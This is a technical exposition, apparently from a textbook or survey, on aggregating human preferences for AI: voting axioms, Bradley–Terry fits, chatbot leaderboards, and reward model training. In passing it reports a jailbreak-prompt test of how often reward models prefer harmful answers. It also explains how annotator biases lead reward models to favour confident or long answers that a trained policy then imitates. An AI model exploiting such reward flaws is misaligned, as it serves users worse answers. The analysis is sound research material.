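The Borda count also rewards insincere votes. If the 51% in the earlier example claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, and A, their favourite, would win.

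To see the effect of hidden context in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, and tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

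| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model has no information about which standard an annotator applied, so in its scores helpfulness partly compensates for harm. The researchers also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution indicates that judgements of the answer depend on something missing from the model's input. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution penalises answers that do badly by one of the standards. With the better of two versions, the harmful answer scored higher on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, about half the combined model's rate. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the combined model's. The test measured which answers the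 reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

### Which voting axioms fail

Social choice theorists study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and they evaluate voting rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the ranking must place the first above the second. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking matches the majority preference on every pair of answers, the rule must return that ranking.

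The 51–49 example violates the second axiom, since the majorities give the order A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C. It doesn't violate Pareto optimality, because everyone prefers B to C and the fit also ranks B above C. With a free strength for each option and a balanced schedule, the fit always satisfies Pareto optimality, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has a higher total of win rates.

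Ge and colleagues prove that even Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Their proof starts with three answers, each with two features, whose values are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Some voters rank the answers in that order and the rest in reverse. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts the middle answer's reward halfway between the other two, so the second feature must have a weight of zero.

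Yet every voter may value the second feature. If one group's weights are (1, 5) and the other's are (−5, 3), both groups value it and produce the rankings in the example. The fit gives it no weight because the disagreement over the first feature already accounts for the votes. Ge and colleagues then add more answers until the fit reverses a preference that all the voters share. The result holds for a broad family of training losses, so replacing the logistic function with a similar curve doesn't prevent this.

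In practice, a reward model is a deep network that learns its own features, so it can avoid some of these conflicts. The theorem applies most directly when a developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also constructs a rule that satisfies both axioms for linear rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

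### What near-copies do

A developer can move its model into first place by releasing a slightly worse version of it. In the 51–49 example, A might at first compete only with B, and lead. B's developer then releases C, which everyone ranks just below B. B wins every contest against C, while A wins only 51% of its contests against C, so B moves into first place.

Adding an exact copy of a model can also change the order. Suppose 35% of judges rank A over B over C, 25% rank A over C over B, and 40% rank B over C over A. A's win rates add up to 1.20 and B's to 1.15, so A is first. A second copy of C raises A's total by 0.60 and B's by 0.75, their win rates against C. B then leads 1.90 to 1.80, although 60% of judges still rank A first.

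One remedy is to give each copy of C half the weight, which restores the original order. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions a 2025 analysis showing that a suitable reweighting can make the Bradley–Terry loss robust to copies. But someone has to decide which options count as copies, which is hard because two versions of a chatbot are rarely identical.

Arena's weights don't solve this problem because they count every opponent equally. Five similar versions of one chatbot therefore affect everyone else's score five times as much as a single version would.

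### A reply based on single labels

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why this kind of training works so well in practice if it fails such basic axioms. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair of answers. If every pair has exactly one label, each recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and an answer's win rates add up to the number of rivals it beat. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule, which satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If one answer beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the rule also ranks it first.

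This guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the population they came from. Suppose three randomly chosen judges each label a different pair in the 51–49 example. A beats both rivals 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51), B beats both 49% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. So B comes first almost twice as often as A, although most judges prefer A. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. To the extent that it treats them alike, it averages over labels from different people, and the population's win rates matter again.

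The assumption doesn't hold on a leaderboard, where the same two chatbots may meet thousands of times. Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers replace multiple labels for a pair with one label for the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule and satisfies all the axioms discussed here, if each judge supplies a complete ranking. In the 51–49 example, A would come first with two majority wins. However, a 51–49 split would count as much as a unanimous vote.

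Xiao and colleagues also question whether a chatbot should have a single best answer. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, always giving the first ignores the minority, so they propose giving the two answers in those proportions. They find that standard training can achieve this when one set of strengths describes all the votes, but that it cannot meet a stricter requirement of fairness across groups with conflicting preferences.

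### What anonymous votes can't reveal

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous votes on one pair can't tell a developer whether voters belong to different groups. Suppose the votes split 50–50 and ties aren't allowed. The voters might all be unsure and vote differently from day to day. They might form two equal camps that never change their minds. Or they might have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. All three produce the same data, so more votes won't distinguish them.

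If people are unsure, more votes will give a better average. If people fall into two camps, each camp may need its own answer. If nobody has a preference, the developer should stop forcing them to choose.

Asking the same person twice shows whether people belong to fixed camps. Two different people disagree half the time in all three cases. One person's two votes also disagree half the time if they are random, but never if the person belongs to a fixed camp. In general, the disagreement rate between people minus the rate within a person equals τ/2, where τ measures stable differences between people on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing ties then distinguishes people who are unsure from people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data, but their advice is easy to follow because a developer can collect repeat votes from a small sample and use ordinary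 votes for the rest.

Votes on many pairs contain more information, if we assume enough about the groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if voters form exactly two groups, each group follows the Bradley–Terry model and there are at least five options, then the exact win rates almost always determine the options' strengths in each group and the groups' sizes. Four options aren't enough because there are more unknowns than win rates. With n options, the two groups have 2(n − 1) unknown strengths, plus one unknown for their relative size. Four options therefore give seven unknowns but only six win rates, while five give nine unknowns and ten win rates.

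*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) demonstrates the idea in a toy experiment, where a model that assumes two annotators recovers both sets of preferences without knowing who cast which vote. Real voters may form any number of groups, none of which follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and real win rates contain sampling error. Even a perfect recovery wouldn't show which group a particular voter belongs to. Without voter identities, the data can only show which groups would fit if the assumptions were true, not whether those groups are real.

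### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Prompts are easier to separate than voters because the prompt is on record. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each chatbot's strength vary with the type of prompt:

θm(x) = β0m + x·βm,

where x records which of ten tags apply to the prompt, such as "code", "math" or "creative writing", and βm contains chatbot m's gain or loss for each tag. They fitted this to votes on ten chatbots from Arena's public release of about 140,000 comparisons. For each type of prompt, they calculated intervals for the differences between chatbots and derived from these the range of ranks each one could hold.

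Some chatbots' ranks changed a lot with the mix of tags. Grok-4 came last for a mix typical of complex coding tasks and first for one typical of creative tasks, and in both cases its interval contained no other rank. Qwen-Max was second for coding (with a range of 1–3) and ninth for creative tasks (4–10). ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the top five for every individual tag.

Most of the other ranks were very uncertain. For prompts tagged only "problem solving", eight of the ten chatbots could have been anywhere from first to at least eighth. The clear results also need some caution, because each interval covers only one chatbot and one type of prompt, and with so many intervals a few will be wrong by chance. The formula also assumes that the effects of tags add up, which may be wrong for a prompt with six of them. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a swing from last place to first,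 and a developer choosing a coding assistant would learn more from the coding ranking than from the overall one.

Topic tags may not be the best way to group prompts, because one mathematics question may need only a remembered fact and another a long derivation. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, group prompts partly by which models do well on them. Their algorithm starts with random groups. It then repeatedly fits a set of Bradley–Terry strengths for each group and shifts each prompt towards the groups whose strengths best explain its results and whose prompts have similar wording. A prompt can belong partly to several groups.

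On prompts the algorithm hadn't seen, its rankings scored on average 17.64 percentage points higher on a measure of predictive fit than rankings based on human-labelled topics, and 18.02 points higher than those based on wording alone. Much of this gain depends on knowing the result of one comparison between two models on each new prompt, which the algorithm uses to place the prompt. When it had only the text, its advantage over grouping by wording was about one point on each of three benchmarks. The comparisons came from benchmark scores rather than people's votes, so they don't show how well the method would handle differences in taste.

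### Replacing one ranking with a small set

Moondra and colleagues go further and argue that a single ranking of chatbots is misleading. They grouped Arena votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these, then fitted a ranking to each group and one to all the votes, giving 389 rankings of 52 chatbots. From these they chose small sets, which they call portfolios. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner at least some minimum probability of winning, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. A portfolio of five rankings covered over 96% of 89,193 decisive votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold, apparently a probability of 65%.

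These figures don't show that voters fall into five groups. A portfolio gets credit for a vote if any of its rankings fits it, and nobody has to choose that ranking beforehand. Five random orderings with large gaps between the chatbots would each have a 50% chance of favouring the winner of a given vote, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. Rankings based on few votes tend to have large gaps for the same reason that an undefeated chatbot gets an extreme score. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the votes they had used to fit the rankings.

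Two of their other arguments have similar problems. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out with opposing votes on the same pair, but this happens whenever the favourite wins 64% of the time, even if every voter has the same tastes. They also describe the top 50 chatbots as nearly equal because they take a 50-point gap to mean a 53% win rate, but it means 57% on the chess scale that Arena uses.

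The evidence on language is stronger. Rankings for a single language had much larger gaps between chatbots than rankings for random groups of votes or for votes cast in the same hour, which suggests that speakers of one language agree with each other more than with everyone else. Group size could explain part of this, since smaller groups produce larger gaps by chance. A fair test would compare groups of equal size and score each ranking on votes that weren't used to fit it.

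The portfolio idea is more convincing for choosing which chatbots to offer. The first six in the overall ranking included three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which presumably please many of the same people. Moondra and colleagues estimate that those six would satisfy 21% of voters to a strict standard, while six chosen to complement each other would satisfy 39% or 61%, depending on the selection method. The exact figures are doubtful because the researchers used the same 389 rankings to infer what each voter would think of chatbots they never saw. But a varied set has an obvious advantage if users can choose among the chatbots in it.

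### The cost of finer rankings

Splitting the votes leaves fewer for each ranking, which widens the margin of error. If 18,500 votes between two equal chatbots give a margin of ±5 points, splitting them evenly among ten types of prompt gives ±16 points for each type.

Some of Moondra and colleagues' groups are much smaller. They accepted any group with at least 50 votes, but connecting 52 chatbots takes at least 51 head-to-head votes. In the group for Italian creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 had beaten an experimental Amazon model. The fit placed all four in a single order, even though neither chatbot in the first pair had faced either one in the second.

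A formula like the one Avelar Menendez and colleagues use reduces the problem by sharing information between prompts, but it can't make up for a lack of data. In an older set of about 55,000 votes, they let the strengths of five chatbots vary with prompt length. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last for prompts shorter than 14 tokens. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, each chatbot could have held any of the five ranks.

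A separate ranking is worth having when the groups differ by more than the extra sampling error. When they don't, a compromise is to pull each group's score towards the overall score:

adjusted score = w × group score + (1 − w) × overall score, where w = V/(V + s²).

V is the variance of the true differences between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's score. Suppose a chatbot has a well-measured overall score of 1,500, and its true scores in different languages typically differ from that by 20 points. If about 75 votes in Thai give it a score of 1,560 with a standard error of 40, w is 0.2 and the adjusted score is 1,512. If its Thai score is still 1,560 after about 1,200 votes, the standard error is 10, w is 0.8, and the adjusted score rises to 1,548.

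## Training a reward model on preference pairs

Arena's fit produces a table with one strength per chatbot. A reward model replaces the table with a network that takes an answer as input and outputs its strength.

### The loss and its gradient

Developers usually build this network from an existing language model. In the standard design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model reads the prompt x and the answer y and produces a list of numbers φ(x, y), its internal representation at the last token. A new final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products to give the reward r(x, y). For Llama 7B, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

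Let Δ be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice is σ(Δ), and maximum likelihood maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Training software minimises by convention, so the sign changes, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). To reduce the loss, training therefore moves the network's parameters in the direction

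(1 − σ(Δ)) × (∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected)),

where ∇r is the direction in which a reward rises fastest. The step widens the gap between the two rewards. Its weight, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the network gave to the choice the annotator didn't make.

| Reward gap before the step | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
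| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the chosen response already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the model predicts only a 73% chance that it is preferred, so the label still widens the gap with a weight of 0.27. If many people judge that pair and 27% of them disagree, each of their labels narrows the gap with a weight of 0.73. The two effects cancel, since 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.27 × 0.73, and the gap stays at 1. With a single label, there is no opposing effect, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as an undefeated chatbot's estimated strength grows without limit. Lambert reports that most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

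Suppose the list has only two numbers and training changes only the final layer. The chosen answer has 2 more of the first feature than the rejected answer and 1 less of the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the reward gap is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.27 × 2 = 0.054 and the second falls by 0.027. The gap is now 1.13 and the prediction is 76%. The same step raises the reward of every other answer that is high in the first feature, including answers that no annotator has read.

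### From video clips to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues applied this loss to video clips in 2017. Their network gave a reward to each moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the totals for two clips. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

0.9 × σ(Δ) + 0.05.

The correction reduces the effect of careless labels on the network. A label that contradicts a reward gap of 6 has a gradient weight of almost 1 under the plain loss but only 0.04 under the corrected loss, because a gap that large makes annotator error the more likely explanation for the disagreement.

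OpenAI used the method on a much wider range of tasks when it trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages. GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked sets of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to earn high rewards. The reward model had 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable.

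Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which make six to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, every answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on each answer eight times. The pairs are also partly redundant, because a ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible orders), while 36 independent yes-or-no results could carry 36.

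OpenAI solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. The network then processes each answer once and gets one update for the whole ranking. It no longer overfitted, and its predictions for new pairs improved considerably. Averaging also stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with six.

Lambert describes another way to use rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best of those left, and so on. This avoids splitting the ranking into pairs, but it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives for sets of more than two answers.

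OpenAI tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of the contractors who labeled its training data. It split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out, so most of what they learned also applied to contractors outside the training groups.

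The reward model's score of 72% is harder to judge. Two contractors agreed on a pair 72.6% of the time, but the best possible score may be higher, depending on how their disagreements were distributed. If every pair were equally contentious, contractors would split 84–16 on each, and a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a random contractor 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible score would be 73%. The reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it.

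### Answers that nobody has compared

Most answers in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, and the answers that a policy generates during training appear in none, so the accuracy of the reward model's scores depends on how well the network generalises.

On a leaderboard, indirect comparisons need a connected comparison graph. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a similar condition for networks. Suppose two reward functions predict almost the same gaps for every training pair but score the test answers very differently. The training data can't tell us which of them is right. Pukdee and colleagues call the smallest possible value of the following ratio the connectivity:

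(average squared difference between their gaps on training pairs) / (variance of the difference between their rewards on test answers).

The minimum is over all reward functions the network could represent, and the variance is taken within each prompt. If a table stored a separate strength for each answer, the measure would reduce to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. A network can connect answers through shared features instead of shared opponents.

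The size of the gaps also matters, because an error smaller than the true gap can't put two answers in the wrong order. To study both effects, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They trained only the final layer on top of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on pairs from UltraFeedback that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
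|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while the test covered general instructions. This mismatch probably explains their low connectivity and accuracy. SHP did better despite smaller gaps. But there are only four datasets, and the theory predicts the opposite order for the two that focus on safety. We would also expect UltraFeedback to do best on its own test questions. Connectivity looks more useful for flagging unsuitable data than for predicting accuracy.

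Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model can, in principle, generalise from sparse comparisons. They assume the true reward is a smooth function of the text's representation, few pairs have win rates near 0 or 1, and the network is suitably sized and comes close to the best fit. Under these assumptions, the estimated rewards approach the true ones, up to an added constant, as the number of pairs grows.

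The guarantee is weak for datasets of realistic size. If the representation has d numbers and the reward function is roughly twice differentiable, the bound on the prediction error shrinks with the number of pairs n at best like n^(−4/(4 + d)), apart from logarithmic terms. With d = 4,096, a million times as many pairs would reduce the bound by about 1%. Reward models learn much faster, presumably because people's preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 independent features. The theorem shows that sparse comparisons don't rule out success, but it doesn't explain why reward models succeed with the amount of data they have.

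The proof also helps in choosing which answers to compare. The reward gap can be measured most reliably between answers of similar quality, because an error of one percentage point in the predicted win rate changes the gap by 0.04 when the true rate is 50%, but by about half a unit when it is 98%.

### One unknown constant per prompt

Rewards learned from same-prompt pairs can be compared only within a prompt, because each prompt has an arbitrary constant. Suppose one input to the network's final layer measures only how hard the prompt is. Both answers have the same value for it, so it cancels from the gap between their rewards, and the comparisons provide no evidence about its weight. The network still adds the weighted input to each reward, so a high reward may reflect the kind of prompt rather than a good answer. Rewards from different prompts may still be comparable, but the training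 objective does not ensure this.

Developers often shift the rewards before reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues normalized theirs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, and OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Such a shift adds the same constant to every reward, so it doesn't determine how rewards for different prompts compare. This doesn't matter when picking the best of several answers to one prompt.

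Comparing answers to different prompts would provide the missing information. An annotator would see, for example, a poem written for one prompt and code written for another, and judge which answered its prompt better. In theory, such comparisons can also produce more accurate labels, because the answers tend to differ more in quality. In one case that Sun and colleagues work out, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts led to better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were very similar. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, which scored all answers on one scale. People might not be able to do that consistently.

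### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues also question whether reward modelling needs the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a developer generates 500 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards, such as squaring them when they are all positive, would not change which answer is kept. For this purpose, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, even if all its predicted win rates are wrong.

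The argument is weaker when training maximises an average reward. Suppose a policy can write either safe answers, worth 1 each, or bold ones, worth 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. If it can't tell in advance which bold answers will succeed, bold answers are better on average, at 1.5. A reward model that gives the successful ones 1.5 instead of 3 still ranks every answer correctly, but the average for bold answers drops to 0.75, so the policy would learn to write safe ones. The size of the gaps between rewards also matters when training balances reward against another goal, as reinforcement learning for language models usually does.

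If only the order of answers matters, simpler methods can be used. Sun and colleagues labelled every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, then trained an ordinary classifier on single answers. They used the classifier's log-odds that an answer won its comparison as the reward. This works with standard tools such as decision trees, since the software processes one answer at a time.

More than 12,000 runs compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers, varying the language model, the dataset, the method of sampling answers, the number of labels and the share of labels that were wrong. Each trained model picked the best of 500 answers, and the reward model that had supplied the labels graded its choices. The classifiers generally picked better answers, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

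Human labels probably contain more noise than that. The agreement between InstructGPT's contractors implies that 16% to 27% of individual labels would go against the majority. These results give developers good reason to try the classifier. But the experiments used small models trained on fixed representations of the text, and the advantage may not carry over when developers train the whole network, as is usual.

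### Preferences compared with ratings

Another alternative, called regression, is to train a network to predict annotators' ratings. Comparisons of regression with training on preference pairs used to be unreliable because the training data differed as well as the method. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer, with no ties allowed, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or showed no overall preference left 7,118 pairs.

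The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strongly people preferred an answer. Wang and colleagues tested two versions that use this information, with m set to 1, 2 or 3 for the three levels:

margin loss: −log σ(Δ − m), and scaled loss: −m log σ(Δ).

If annotators call an answer much better and the current gap is 1, the pair's weight is 0.27 in the plain loss, 0.88 with the margin and 0.81 with scaling. The margin and scaling differ more clearly at larger gaps. At a gap of 5, the weight is still 0.12 with the margin, because that loss keeps pushing the gap well above 3, but only 0.02 with scaling.

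All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports these scores:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
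| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

On a test of this size, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the difference between regression and scaled Bradley–Terry is too small to show which is better. The benefit of scaling is also somewhat uncertain. Lambert notes that Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after the improvements from it had shrunk.

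Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little if the training makes full use of what annotators recorded. With detailed instructions and several annotators per answer, ratings worked just as well as preferences, which weakens the usual argument that comparisons are better because people use rating scales differently. Preferences did add some detail, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. This may explain why combining the methods gave the highest score of the five.

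Predicted ratings, unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, have a meaning on their own. A 4 means a perfectly helpful answer to any prompt, so a developer can discard answers rated below 3. The team's best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and no threshold on that scale has a fixed meaning. A developer can still use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to the same prompt.

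### Scores and written judgements

A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many pairs. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, the network may learn to reward length. One response is to have the reward model write out its reasons before it decides, as a language model does when it acts as a judge. Developers now use several kinds of reward model:

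| Type | What it learns from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Preferences between two answers | One score per answer |
| Regression | Ratings of single answers | A predicted rating |
| Outcome | Whether the final result is correct | A chance of success at each token |
| Process | Whether each step of reasoning is correct | A judgement of each step |
| Generative | Preferences, sometimes with written reasons | A written judgement and a verdict |

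Outcome and process reward models suit mathematics and other tasks whose steps or results can be checked. For open-ended answers, the main alternatives to Bradley–Terry scores are ratings and written judgements.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* still has the fairest comparison between models that give scores and models that write judgements, because both kinds learned from the same people's opinions of the same answers. Models that wrote a justification before naming the winner reached 88.1% at best, below every model that gave scores. Training them to name only the winner raised this to 90.0%. But the training set was small, and the models that wrote justifications were trained only to imitate the annotators' explanations.

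Newer generative models learn by reinforcement. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two answers, separate important differences from matters of style, turn the important ones into criteria and then judge the answers. The model received a reward only if it picked the right answer. The reward was larger when the differences it identified matched a checked list, which discouraged the model from picking the right answer for the wrong reason.

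The 8-billion-parameter version of RightDiff scored 86.1% on RewardBench, behind the 90.4% of ArmoRM, a model of similar size that gives scores. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style can mislead a reward model, RightDiff led by 76.1% to 67.7%. Its average across the two benchmarks was higher than that of any other open-source reward model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which is a narrower result than their claim that it surpasses all such models. The four scoring models they compared date from around 2024 and don't include the best one from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a much larger model that reached 94.1% on RewardBench. RightDiff also started from a newer language model than ArmoRM did, which may account for some of its lead. The results suggest that reward models that write judgements are less easily misled by style than those that give scores, but they don't settle which approach is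 more accurate overall.

Scoring still takes much less compute than writing judgements. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a scoring model needs only one pass through the network per answer, and some have as few as 350 million parameters. A written judgement can take hundreds of tokens, and each token requires another pass. To find the best of 500 answers, a scoring model reads each answer once, while a judge that compares two at a time has to write at least 499 judgements. The judge's preferences may also form cycles, which is impossible with scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scoring with written judgements for efficiency.

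### What the fit recovers when its assumptions fail

Even with unlimited labels and a perfectly flexible network, the preferences in a dataset may not fit any set of rewards. Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which they always do. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen answers come from one distribution, p₊, the rejected answers come from another, p₋, and the two draws are independent. The Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly, with reward

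r(x, y) = log [p₊(y given x) / p₋(y given x)].

Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers cite a source. When only one answer in a pair cites a source, the odds that it is the chosen one are (0.6 × 0.8) to (0.4 × 0.2), or six to one. The reward is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 for an answer with a source and ln(0.4/0.8) = ln ½ for one without. These differ by ln 6, the log of the odds, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

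Developers break the condition when they create chosen answers by correcting rejected ones, because each chosen answer then depends on the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model may still fit the data, since it fits some dependent pairs, but the fit is no longer guaranteed.

When no set of rewards fits the true win rates exactly, training finds the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. (This divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts results that follow another.) The learned reward therefore depends on which answers the developer chose to compare, just as a leaderboard's ranking depends on how often each pair of models is compared when the votes contain cycles.

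They checked this on artificial data. With 131,072 preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points. With the same number of preferences that violated the model, the error was still 6.6 points, although the rewards were about as close to their best values as in the first case. Almost all of that error was misfit, which more data of the same kind can't remove.

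Xing identifies a problem that would remain even if a model reproduced every win rate. Developers usually want to know what people would prefer after careful thought, but annotators may not look closely enough to notice what matters. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

η + β × (difference in considered value),

where β measures how much attention the difference gets and η is a bias towards one answer, for example because of its format. A 60–40 split has log-odds of 0.4. It could come from a difference of 0.4 that everyone sees clearly, or from a difference of 4 that is ten times harder to notice. A small factual error in a fluent answer could produce the second case, but a Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in quality.

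Uneven attention explains why the fit puts B first in the example, even though majorities prefer A to both B and C, and B to C. Suppose the considered values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with no bias. The difference between B and C is obvious, with β = 2. A's advantages are subtle, with β = 0.4 against B and 0.2 against C. These values reproduce the example's win rates, so B gets the highest reward and a policy that maximised this reward would learn to write B, even though the majority picks the better answer in every pair.

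Inattention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose two answers differ by 1 in considered value and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. The developer then needs at least four labels when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1, according to Xing's bound. This assumes the developer knows how attentive the annotators are and that they have no bias.

A reward model can fit annotators' votes well and still learn their biases. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit, but B sounds more confident, and hurried annotators add 1.5 units to B for that confidence. If they credit confidence the same way in every comparison, the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and B's reward is 0.5 higher than A's. No test of the model's fit to these votes could detect the mistake. Detecting it requires other evidence, such as judgements from people with more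 time or better tools for checking the answers.

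## Optimising a policy against a learned reward

A reward model only scores answers, so developers change what a chatbot writes by training its policy to earn high scores. The size of the gap between two answers' scores, and not just their order, determines how strongly training shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring answer.

### Reward minus a penalty

Developers usually look for the policy π that maximises

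E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the answers that π generates. In the second term, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the language model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the answers that π generates. It is zero if training has not changed the policy, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is meant to keep the policy generating the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

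The best policy for this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. With some rearranging, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

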